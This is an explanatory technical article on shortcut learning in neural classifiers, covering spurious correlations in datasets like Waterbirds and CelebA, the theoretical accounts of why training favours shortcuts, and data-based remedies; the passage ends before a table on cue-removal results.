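# Shortcut learning in neural classifiers and how to correct it

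## What a shortcut is and how reliance on one is measured

Shortcut learning is a fault in which a machine-learning model gets right answers by relying on a cue that has nothing to do with the task. Most of the research concerns classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as photographs into fixed categories. Training fits a classifier to examples that people have already sorted, and any cue that goes with the right answer improves the fit. If nearly all the cows in the examples stand on grass, the classifier can learn to identify cows by the grass, and it will then fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach. The usual check, testing on examples held back from training, doesn't catch the fault because the cows in those photographs also stand on grass.

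### The bird example

Much of this research uses Waterbirds, an artificial dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs labelled by species and pasted each one onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds (all the other birds). In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

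The *label* of an image is its correct answer, here waterbird or landbird. A *feature* is any property of the image that a classifier could use, such as the value of one pixel or the colour of a wing. The bird's bill, feet and plumage are *core features*, which are relevant to the intended task. The background is a *shortcut feature*, which predicts the label in the training data but is not relevant to the intended task. The statistical link between background and label is a *spurious correlation*. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation, such as calling every bird over water a waterbird.

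A *group* is the set of all examples that share a label and a value of the shortcut feature. Waterbirds has four. The supplement to *ExMap* (2024), a paper on finding such groups automatically, gives their sizes in the training set:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

*Standard training*, which the papers call empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over all $n$ training examples as small as possible:

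$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the classifier's output for image $x_i$, $y_i$ is the label, and the loss $\ell$ grows as the output gets further from the label. The formula has no separate term for the background. The landbirds on water and the waterbirds on land are the *minority groups*, rare groups in which predicting from the shortcut feature gives the wrong label. Together they account for 240 of the 4,795 terms in the sum, about 5%, which is part of why training favours shortcuts.

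### Two definitions

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. They distinguish shortcuts from overfitted rules, which fit the training data but fail on new data from the same source (an "i.i.d." test set, for independent and identically distributed). Shortcuts work on both, but unlike the intended solution, they fail when the data change systematically.

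In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, a small network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could solve the task: classifying by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. The network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. People expect the network to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the right rule, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

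*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) formally defines shortcuts relative to an intended task. A task maps a set of input features $F_{\text{input}}$ to a set of target features $F_{\text{target}}$, and a subset $F_{\text{relevant}} \subseteq F_{\text{input}}$ is relevant to solving it as intended. Any correlation between an input feature outside that subset and a target feature is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Which features are relevant therefore depends on the task. If an ecologist wanted to sort bird pictures by habitat instead of by type of bird, the background would be the relevant feature and relying on the bird would be a shortcut.

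They also separate spurious correlations by origin. Some are *world-induced*: real waterbirds do spend more time on water, and a perfectly fair sample of bird photographs would show it. Others are *sampling-induced*, products of the way someone collected the data, as when a photographer who signs every picture happens to have shot only the waterbirds. The difference has a practical side. More careful collection can get rid of the signature, but collecting more bird pictures at random will just reproduce the link with water. (Waterbirds itself is an odd case, since its makers put the correlation in by hand to imitate one that exists in the world.)

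Researchers disagree somewhat about how strong a spurious correlation can be. In the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024; journal version 2026), Jiang, Xie and colleagues define it as involving an attribute that is "non-predictive" of the label and occurs with more than one class. Steinmann and colleagues object that this excludes correlations with a coefficient of one. If every waterbird in the training set were on water and every landbird on land, the background would predict the label perfectly in that set but still be irrelevant to the task. The objection seems right, and a perfect correlation is arguably the worst case, because the data then contain no exceptions from which a classifier could learn not to rely on the attribute.

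The two main definitions of a shortcut mostly cover the same cases, but they require different evidence. A model's outputs show directly whether a rule fails on changed data, but they are only indirect evidence of what the model bases its decisions on, which is harder to establish.

### Other names for the same problem

"Clever Hans behaviour" is named after Hans, a horse that performed in Germany in the early twentieth century and appeared to do arithmetic. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to body language cues that his trainer gave unconsciously. Hans could no longer answer when he could not see the questioner's face. Steinmann and colleagues find that the term, as machine-learning researchers use it, corresponds to their definition of a shortcut.

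"Confounder" is used in two ways. In the study of causes, it means a common cause of two things, which makes them correlate although neither affects the other. On one reading of the bird example, the bird is the confounder, because its characteristics determine both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird. Many machine-learning papers instead use the word for the background, and Steinmann and colleagues recommend "shortcut" for that meaning. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also lists simplicity bias, distributionally robust optimisation and invariant risk minimisation as related terms, though the last two are names of remedies.

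### Measuring reliance

A rule that uses only the background correctly classifies all 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 images in the two majority groups of the Waterbirds training set, or 95.0% of the set's 4,795 images. It misclassifies every image in the other two groups.

Let $a_g$ be the accuracy on group $g$ and $p_g$ the share of that group in the data. *Average accuracy* is $\sum_g p_g a_g$, the share of correct answers, which is 95% here. *Average-group accuracy* gives each group the same weight, so it is (100 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 50%. *Worst-group accuracy* is $\min_g a_g$, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, which is zero here. Jiang and colleagues also list *bias-conflicting accuracy*, the mean accuracy over only the groups that go against the training correlation.

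Why bother with the last one? Compare a second bad rule, which answers "landbird" every time:

| Rule | Average | Average-group | Bias-conflicting | Worst-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the background only | 95.0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Always answer "landbird" | 76.8% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The second rule doesn't use the background, yet its worst-group accuracy is just as bad. Low worst-group accuracy is therefore a sign that something is wrong with a classifier, but finding the problem requires comparing accuracy across groups, especially groups with the same label. If accuracy is much lower for waterbirds on land than for waterbirds on water, the background is the most likely cause.

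Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a common image network, that was already trained on other images and trained it further on Waterbirds in the standard way. It classified every training image correctly, including those in the minority groups. On the test set, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The network had fitted the minority-group training images but learned little from them that applied to new ones.

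Naturally collected datasets show the same gap between average and worst-group accuracy. CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits in which the label is hair colour and the shortcut feature is gender. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men, and standard training reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and words like "never" are associated with contradiction. Standard training there reached 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst group.

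The Waterbirds test set, unlike the training set, shows each class equally often on both backgrounds, with 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each. With the training proportions, it would contain only about 64 waterbirds on land, and an accuracy near 60% for that group would have a standard error of about six percentage points, instead of two with 642. To report an average that matches the training distribution, Sagawa and colleagues weight the four group accuracies by the training proportions. Waterbirds on land get a weight of 1.2%, so misclassifying all of them would lower the average by only about one percentage point. The validation set, which researchers use to choose training settings, is balanced in the same way. Its makers warn that with a skewed validation set, as in most real applications, tuning for the worst group would probably be harder and noisier.

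The baseline worst-group accuracy of standard training varies widely between runs. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after a single pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was 6.7% and average accuracy was 93.8%, close to what the background-only rule would score. *ExMap* lists 76.8% and 98.1% for standard training on the same dataset with the same type of network. Average accuracy differs by about four points between these runs, and worst-group accuracy by about seventy. Much of a remedy's reported twenty-point gain over standard training may therefore come from the choice of baseline, so comparisons are safest within one paper.

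All of these measures except the plain average need *group labels*, annotations that record which group each example belongs to. To define the groups, someone must already have thought of the background as a possible shortcut.

### Two cases nobody built on purpose

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two classifiers that did very well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard benchmark of 9,963 photographs. For each prediction they computed an *attribution map*, which scores each part of the image by an estimate of how much it contributed. One classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older, non-neural method. For many horse pictures, its map had high scores in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse images had a tag, previously unnoticed, naming the photograph's source.

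A map alone would be weak evidence, so they edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the model's "horse" prediction, and pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". These are *label-preserving edits*, which change a suspected shortcut feature but not the correct answer. Such a test doesn't require a minority group in the data, but it does require a suspected feature to edit.

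The second classifier, a neural network, based its horse predictions on the horse and rider, and removing the tag made almost no difference to them. But it used a shortcut for aeroplanes, relying on the padding that the researchers had added at the image borders to make the pictures square. For this class, the padding was mostly plain blue sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this shortcut when they inspected individual maps, and found it only when they grouped the maps by similarity and looked at the clusters.

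Hospitals supplied the other well-known case. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to see how well pneumonia detectors carry over from one hospital system to another. Radiographers often place a small metal token on the plate to mark left and right, and the tokens differed enough between sites to make the hospital trivial to identify. Pneumonia was also far more common in the scans from one hospital than in those from another. According to the preprint of the study, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), a calculation that ignored the images and used only each hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUC of 0.861 on pooled data from two of the sites. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks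 a random sick patient above a random healthy one; guessing gives 0.5.)

That figure shows how useful the shortcut was, but not how much any network used it. As evidence of use, Geirhos and colleagues recount that the network could identify hospital systems almost perfectly and did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. Hospitals also differ in their patients and equipment, so some of the drop may have other causes. No one ran a test equivalent to pasting the tag on the Ferrari, so the case is less clear-cut than its fame suggests.

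### Where remedies intervene

The surveys sort remedies by stage. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish changes to the dataset, changes to the model, and changes at inference, when the finished model is in use. Jiang and colleagues divide remedies into data-centric methods, representation learning, post-hoc methods, and a remaining group for special settings. The categories don't match, since giving rare examples more weight is a data-centric method for Jiang and colleagues but a model-level method for Steinmann and colleagues. Sorting remedies by what they act on is simpler and gives five families.

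One way to correct shortcut learning is to change the data, either by masking the shortcut feature or by adding images that break its link with the label, such as birds on random backgrounds. Another is to keep the data and give more weight to examples where the shortcut fails, either throughout training or by *last-layer retraining*, which keeps a trained network's features fixed and refits only its final linear layer. A third group of methods uses the model's explanations. In *explanatory interactive learning* (XIL), a person corrects the model's explanations as well as its predictions, for instance by marking the background as irrelevant, and further training penalises attribution to the background. Steinmann and colleagues give this approach its own heading, but Jiang and colleagues do not.

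Other methods edit concepts inside the network by finding the neurons or directions in its internal representation that encode the background and suppressing them. Both surveys cover these methods, under headings such as pruning and feature disentanglement. The last family uses better pretraining, in the hope that a network pretrained broadly enough will rely less on the shortcut. This is not a main category in either survey, though Jiang and colleagues discuss large pretrained models as a possible help.

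## Why training produces shortcuts

Researchers explain shortcut learning in two ways, which lead to different remedies. The *data account* attributes it to the training set. Labels don't specify which of several predictive features the task is about, and the shortcut feature may predict the labels better than a noisy core feature does. The *learner account* attributes it to the training procedure. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps that reduce the loss, favours some features over others even when the core feature predicts every label correctly.

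If the training data alone explain shortcuts, a bird classifier should use the background only as far as it improves predictions. It should ignore the background when the bird alone determines every label and some training images show birds against atypical backgrounds. If the learner itself contributes to shortcuts, the classifier should use the background more than the statistics of the training set justify.

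### When the data favour the shortcut

The stars-and-moons pictures contained no exceptions to the position rule. Waterbirds contains exceptions to the background rule, but exceptions help only if the core feature is reliable. Suppose the photographs are so blurry that the bird indicates the right label 90% of the time and the background 95% of the time, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the background is right are 0.95 × 0.10 to 0.05 × 0.90, or about two to one. The most accurate rule therefore uses the background to predict the label in every image, and more photographs from the same source won't change that.

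Colored MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits in two colours. The task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but 25% of the labels are wrong, so a rule based on the digit's shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour matches the label in 90% of one part of the training data and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) report in *Gradient Starvation* that standard training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on the test data. The same procedure on grey images reached 73.0% on the test data.

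*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that there is a trade-off between reliance on a spurious correlation and test loss, so some reliance can improve performance on data from the training distribution. Removing a classifier's reliance on the shortcut may therefore lower its average accuracy.

Waterbirds is harder for the data account to explain because the bird's species determines the label in every image. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, point out that the best possible classifier for such data ignores the background, yet standard training produces classifiers that rely on it. The bird may still be hard to make out, for example because it is small or half hidden, which would make the core feature noisy in practice. This is hard to settle with photographs, so much of the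 evidence comes from artificial datasets where experimenters control how well each feature predicts the label.

### Simplicity bias

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of gradient descent to find models that rely on simple features. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures how simple a feature is by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, so the boundary needs four pieces.

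In one experiment, each of a dataset's 50 features predicted the label perfectly. One feature was linear and the other 49 were 5-slab features. To see which ones a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values across examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network to guessing, while shuffling all 49 others at once did not change its answers.

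They got the same result with images. Each of the 50,000 training pictures had a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

In these two experiments the features were about equally predictive, so there was little reason in the data to use one rather than another. Shah and colleagues then weakened the simple feature so that it predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each of the complex features (with seven bands) still predicted it perfectly. The data account implies that the networks should switch to the complex features, but they didn't. Their test accuracy stayed at about 95%, and shuffling the simple feature again reduced their accuracy to chance. Networks of the same sizes reached 100%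 when the simple feature was removed. So the bias lowered accuracy even on data from the training distribution, which the data account can't explain.

Banded features are artificial. Extending the results from these datasets to real shortcuts, such as backgrounds and hospital tokens, depends on those shortcuts also being simple, which Shah and colleagues state as a hypothesis. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) adds that simplicity bias can do harm even in balanced data without obvious shortcuts, if some groups are more complex for the model than others. If that is right, balancing a dataset may not be enough to prevent the harm.

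### Predictive and available features

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature. Its *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data. Its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Simplicity and size both contribute to availability.

In their main experiment, Hermann and colleagues gave each of 3,200 training examples a core value and a shortcut value, and embedded both in an input of 100 numbers. They could amplify either value by multiplying its contribution to the input. Because the two values were correlated, even a statistically optimal classifier would use the shortcut to some extent. To exclude the reliance that the data can explain, they defined *shortcut bias* as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's reliance, on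 a scale from −1 to 1.

When the two features were equally predictive, the networks were biased towards the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied mainly on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. For example, they did so with a shortcut of predictivity 0.85 and a core feature of predictivity 0.90 when the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much. The bias grew with network depth and was smaller in networks without nonlinear units.

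Size in an image has the same effect. The experimenters drew a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, and made the shortcut shape cover four times as many pixels as the core shape. ResNet-18, a common image network, was biased towards the larger shape even when that shape's colour was less predictive. In bird photographs, the background usually covers more of the image than the bird does. The experimenters resampled the Waterbirds dataset so that the bird had predictivity 0.99, and made the background more and more predictive. Accuracy on birds over the wrong background fell much further than an optimal classifier's would have. Making the bird larger, removing patches of background or taking away the background's colour each raised that accuracy.

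The trade-off between a feature's predictivity and its amplification can also be derived for a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (a common nonlinear unit). Let $a_i$ be the amplification of feature $i$, and let $\mu_i$ be a number that grows with its predictivity. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a_i\mu_i$, so it is more sensitive to a shortcut with half the core feature's $\mu$ if the shortcut's amplification is more than twice as large. A linear network has no such difference in sensitivity. The derivation assumes very little scatter within each class, and the difference first appears in a ninth derivative, so I would trust it for the direction of the bias but not for its size.

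### Gradient starvation

Simplicity and availability help to explain which feature a network learns first. As Puli and colleagues object, they don't explain why the network fails to learn the core feature even after long training. One proposed mechanism for this failure is *gradient starvation*. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how the more frequent features in a class slow down the learning of rarer ones.

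Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss. For a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and a score $f$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-yf})$, and an example's influence on the next training step is proportional to the size of the slope, $1/(1+e^{yf})$. The size of the slope is 0.5 at the start, when the score is zero, and falls to about 0.007 once the background alone gives a photograph of a waterbird on water a score of 5. The photograph then has almost no effect on any weight in the network, including those that would have come to detect the bill and feet.

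Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another when strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens with cross-entropy loss in a simplified, linearised network when two features have unequal strength and their learning is coupled. They also demonstrated it with two crescent-shaped clusters of points. When no straight line could separate the clusters, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line just fitted between the clusters, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

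Their remedy, *spectral decoupling*, adds a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}f^2$ on the network's scores, so that no feature can push a score very high by itself. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. They note that starvation isn't always harmful. If the dominant feature is still valid in the test data, failing to learn the weaker ones can protect a network from overfitting.

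### The preference for large margins

The *margin* of an example is the classifier's score multiplied by the example's label $y$, which is 1 or -1, so the margin is positive when the answer is right. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the margin is $y\,w\cdot x$. The *max-margin classifier* is the one with the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss converges to the direction of this classifier whenever a linear rule can separate the classes.

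Suppose every training input is $(y, 3y)$, with the core feature first. Both features predict the label perfectly, but the shortcut feature has larger numbers. Each example imposes the same condition:

$$w_1 + 3w_2 \ge 1$$

The weights (1, 0), which use only the core feature, satisfy it and have length 1. The shortest solution is (0.1, 0.3), with length 0.32, so the max-margin weights are proportional to (1, 3). Now take a waterbird, with label $y=1$, and flip the shortcut, which gives the input (1, −3). With weights (1, 3), its score is 1 − 9 = −8, a confident wrong answer. (If there were several shortcut features, their contributions would add up in the same way.)

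A single exception changes this. A training example of the form $(y, -3y)$ adds the condition $w_1 - 3w_2 \ge 1$. Adding the two conditions gives $w_1 \ge 1$, so the shortest solution is now (1, 0), which ignores the shortcut. In such a simple dataset, the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut however rare the exceptions are. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) investigated why classifiers nevertheless fail on Waterbirds, which has 240 exceptions, and found two reasons.

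Classifiers rely on shortcuts partly because gradient descent takes a long time to correct them. Suppose 95% of the examples are $(y, 3y)$ and 5% are $(y, -3y)$, where $y$ is the label and the second coordinate is the shortcut. The first step from zero weights goes in the direction $(1, 2.7)$, because the exceptions cancel only a little of the shortcut's contribution. Later steps correct this, but they shrink as the loss falls. The shortcut's share of the score declines only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time, and it declines more slowly when the correlation is stronger. Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this effect in neural networks by taking a balanced dataset and copying its majority examples until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. Copies don't change the max-margin solution, but the networks became more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut feature.

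The other reason is geometric. In real images the core feature isn't a single clean number, and a classifier needs longer weights to separate more images by shape, perhaps because a bigger sample contains more awkward cases. Let $r$ be the length of the core-feature weights needed for the minority images alone, divided by the length needed for all images. With few exceptions, $r$ is small, and the cheapest solution uses the shortcut for the majority and short core weights for the rest. For a shortcut feature with values ±1, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that its weight $w_s$ satisfies

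$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

If $r$ is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Flipping the shortcut then lowers a score by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify an example whose margin was 1. If $r$ is 1, the weight can't be above zero.

### Why a few exceptions need not help a large network

A large network can also memorise the exceptions, as the ResNet-50 in the original Waterbirds study apparently did.

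Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, varied model size while giving each group the same total weight in the loss. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group test accuracy of 74.4%. This fell below 40% in *overparameterised* networks, which are more than large enough to fit every training example, although average accuracy improved. On Waterbirds, they fitted linear classifiers to random combinations of a fixed network's features. A classifier with 90 of these combinations reached 73.4% on the worst group, but classifiers large enough to fit all the training images reached at most 57.6%.

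One explanation is that training favours the solution that requires the least memorisation. In a linear model of this, each example has a core feature, a shortcut feature and many random noise features. Each example's noise pattern is almost unique, so the classifier can use it to correct that example's score without affecting the others, but each correction makes the weight vector longer. A classifier that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the minority examples, while one that uses a noisy core feature has to memorise every example that feature gets wrong, in all the groups. If every correction adds the same length, the background rule on Waterbirds needs a shorter weight vector than a bird-based rule that misclassifies more than 240 of the 4,795 images, or 5%.

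In simulations with 90% majority examples, large models did worse on the worst group. This harm disappeared when the experimenters replaced the shortcut feature with noise or made the groups equal in size. The theorem requires a majority of at least 99.95%.

This explanation relies partly on the data account because it requires a noisy core feature. Puli and colleagues produced shortcut learning without that noise. In their simulation, the core feature always equalled the label, while the shortcut feature was ten times as large and agreed with the label in 90% of cases. Another 298 features were pure noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples, so it had far fewer weights than examples and wasn't overparameterised. It classified all the training examples correctly. But after 50,000 passes through the data, its accuracy was still below 40% on a test set where the shortcut agreed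 with the label in only 10% of cases. Its accuracy was about 90% on the test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% on the rest.

The classifier can use the noise features to get the exceptions right in training without any help from the core feature. Adding one exception's noise pattern to the classifier's weights moves that example's score by about 298 units in the right direction, but moves any other example's score by only about 17 units (the square root of 298) in a random direction.

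### How much of the problem is the margin?

If large margins cause shortcut learning, a loss that encourages equal margins on all examples should help. Puli and colleagues tested four such losses, including spectral decoupling. In their simulated task, a classifier with exactly equal margins has to rely on the core feature alone. The gains were smaller on real benchmarks. Worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% with standard training to 75.9–80.5% on Waterbirds, and from 72.8% to 79.4–82.8% on CelebA, over two runs each.

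Spectral decoupling alone gained about nine points on CelebA in the experiment by Puli and colleagues, against 43 in the one by Pezeshki and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from the baseline, which is standard training. Puli and colleagues tuned its learning rate and weight decay, and those two settings alone changed its worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that the margin can't be the only cause. They studied linear networks on data that form clusters, with most examples in clusters that share the shortcut feature. As the penalty in spectral decoupling grows without limit, the decision boundary approaches the one that squared-error training produces, and that boundary still leans towards the shortcut. For clusters whose centres are at right angles and at distance 1 from the origin, the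 weight on a cluster's direction is

$$\frac{\pi}{v+\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the cluster's share of the data and $v$ is the average variance within clusters. With $v=1$, a cluster with 95% of the data gets a weight of 0.49 and one with 5% gets 0.05. With $v=0.001$, the weights are 0.999 and 0.98, almost equal. This helps to explain why Hermann and colleagues, who assumed very little scatter, found no bias in linear networks.

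I think this result supports the data account as much as the learner account. The boundary that Lim and colleagues describe is the best linear fit to the training distribution, so a better optimiser would find the same one. They also report that in a pretrained ResNet-18, the labels that follow the shortcut are more available than the true labels on both Waterbirds and CelebA. But they chose those shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the finding is less independent than it looks.

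*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that the max-margin classifier favours directions in which the data vary most. *Whitening* rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction. Applying it to the features of trained networks before fitting a linear classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on Waterbirds and also improved it on CelebA. It produced no significant gain on MultiNLI, perhaps because negation words aren't a simple feature or because the task sometimes needs them. Whitening also wouldn't help with the inputs $(y, 3y)$, because they vary in only one direction. The weights stay proportional to (1, 3) until the data contain an exception.

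### Which remedies each account favours

On the data account, the remedy has to add information that the training set lacks. New images can break the link between background and label, or a person can mark the background as irrelevant. The learner account supports changes to the training procedure, such as penalties on large scores or whitening, which don't require anyone to identify the shortcut. It also supports cropping or shrinking backgrounds, even when their correlation with the label stays the same. Better pretraining makes sense on both accounts if it makes the core feature less noisy and easier to extract.

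Giving more weight to the exceptions already in a dataset doesn't change the max-margin solution, because that solution depends on which examples are present, not on their weights. Discarding majority examples can change it. Sagawa and colleagues trained an overparameterised network on only 3.4% of the CelebA training set, with groups of equal size, and it reached 84.9% accuracy on the worst group.

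Even a better training procedure does not identify the intended feature. Without any colour labels, spectral decoupling reached 68.4% accuracy on the Colored MNIST test set, compared with 23.7% for standard training. But Pezeshki and colleagues chose its settings with access to the test data, as is usual for this benchmark, and in those data the correlation between colour and label is reversed. On the training data, spectral decoupling scored 70.0% and standard training scored 91.1%, so someone with only data like the training set would have had reason to prefer the classifier that relied on colour.

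## Changing the training data

If training favours whatever predicts the label, the most direct remedy is to stop the shortcut feature from predicting it. Suppose someone pastes every bird in Waterbirds onto a background drawn at random, with a new draw on each pass through the data. Let $c$ be the bird, $s$ the new background and $y$ the label. The draw ignores both the bird and the label, so

$$P(y \mid c, s) = \frac{P(y,c)\,P(s)}{P(c)\,P(s)} = P(y \mid c).$$

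The background adds no information about the label beyond what the bird provides, so no learner can improve its predictions by using the background. This holds even for the blurry photographs in the earlier example.

The remedy also counteracts the learner's own bias, at least in simple cases. In the earlier example where 95% of the inputs were $(y, 3y)$ and 5% were $(y, -3y)$, the first step of gradient descent went in the direction (1, 2.7). If edits make the two types equally common, their contributions to the shortcut's weight cancel and the first step goes in the direction (1, 0). The same happens at every later step, so the shortcut's weight stays at zero.

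All of this depends on edits that preserve the label. Whether an edit does so depends on the task. Pasting a duck into a forest, for example, would make the label wrong for an ecologist who sorts pictures by habitat. The edit also mustn't hide the evidence for the label, as a crop that removes a duck's feet and bill would. Nor should it leave a trace that correlates with the label. If only the waterbirds got new backgrounds, the pasted outlines would become a shortcut feature themselves.

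### Generic augmentation

Some edits can be made without knowing what the shortcut is. *Mixup* blends two training images and blends their labels in the same proportion. *CutMix* pastes a rectangle from one image into another and weights the two labels by the share of the area each image covers.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Eight of them were trained on mixed or partly masked images. On a test that presents shapes and textures separately, these eight made more use of both than a baseline trained with random cropping alone, and had a stronger relative preference for shape (p = 0.002).

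A network that uses more features can still use the shortcut. If mixup combines 70% of a waterbird on water with 30% of a landbird on land, the new label is 70% waterbird and the new background is 70% water, so the background predicts the mixed label as well as it predicted the original ones. Horizontal flips have the same limitation because they don't change whether the background is water or land.

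### Repainting images

Style augmentation requires a suspicion about what the network relies on, in this case surface texture. The suspicion became widespread through Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, the standard type of image network at the time.)

The researchers used style transfer, which repaints one image with the texture (surface patterns) of another, to make 1,280 *cue-conflict* images, such as a cat with elephant skin. The source pictures came from 16 everyday categories, and all four networks tested had classified every one correctly. People and networks then chose one category for each cue-conflict image. *Shape bias* is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, and between 17.2% and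 42.9% for the other three networks.

To change this, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The painting is unrelated to the category, so texture no longer predicts the label, but the outlines mostly survive. As a check, they trained a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top five guesses included the right category for 70.0% of ordinary images but only 10.0% of repainted ones. An unrestricted ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on the repainted images by the same measure, and training on them raised its shape bias to 81%.

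On ordinary photographs, the first guess of the network trained on repainted images was right only 60.2% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on the ordinary one raised this to 76.7%. Joint training also lowered the error on a benchmark of 15 image corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, from 76.7 to 69.3.

Geirhos and colleagues attributed this robustness to the use of shape. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tested that explanation by adding other types of images to the training data. They worked with 20 ImageNet categories and counted shape answers on 100 cue-conflict images:

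| Training images | Shape answers out of 100 | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 77.6% |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edges blended with photographs | 22 | 79.0% |

All but the first network also trained on ordinary photographs. Edge drawings, which have no texture, increased the use of shape more than repainting did but didn't make networks more robust to corruption. The most robust network had a fairly weak shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that the shape bias is a by-product. The gain in robustness is therefore poor evidence that repainting removed a harmful shortcut.

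### Was texture the shortcut?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the diagnosis itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They find three faults in the cue-conflict test. First, the texture pictures also contain colour and pieces of shape. Second, style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, which gives texture an advantage in networks that add up local evidence. Third, the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

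Instead of making cues compete, Burgert and colleagues removed one at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut images into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to destroy the overall shape, and used a 6 by 6 grid to destroy local shape as well. A smoothing filter reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. The table gives the accuracy that remained, as a percentage of accuracy on the original images:

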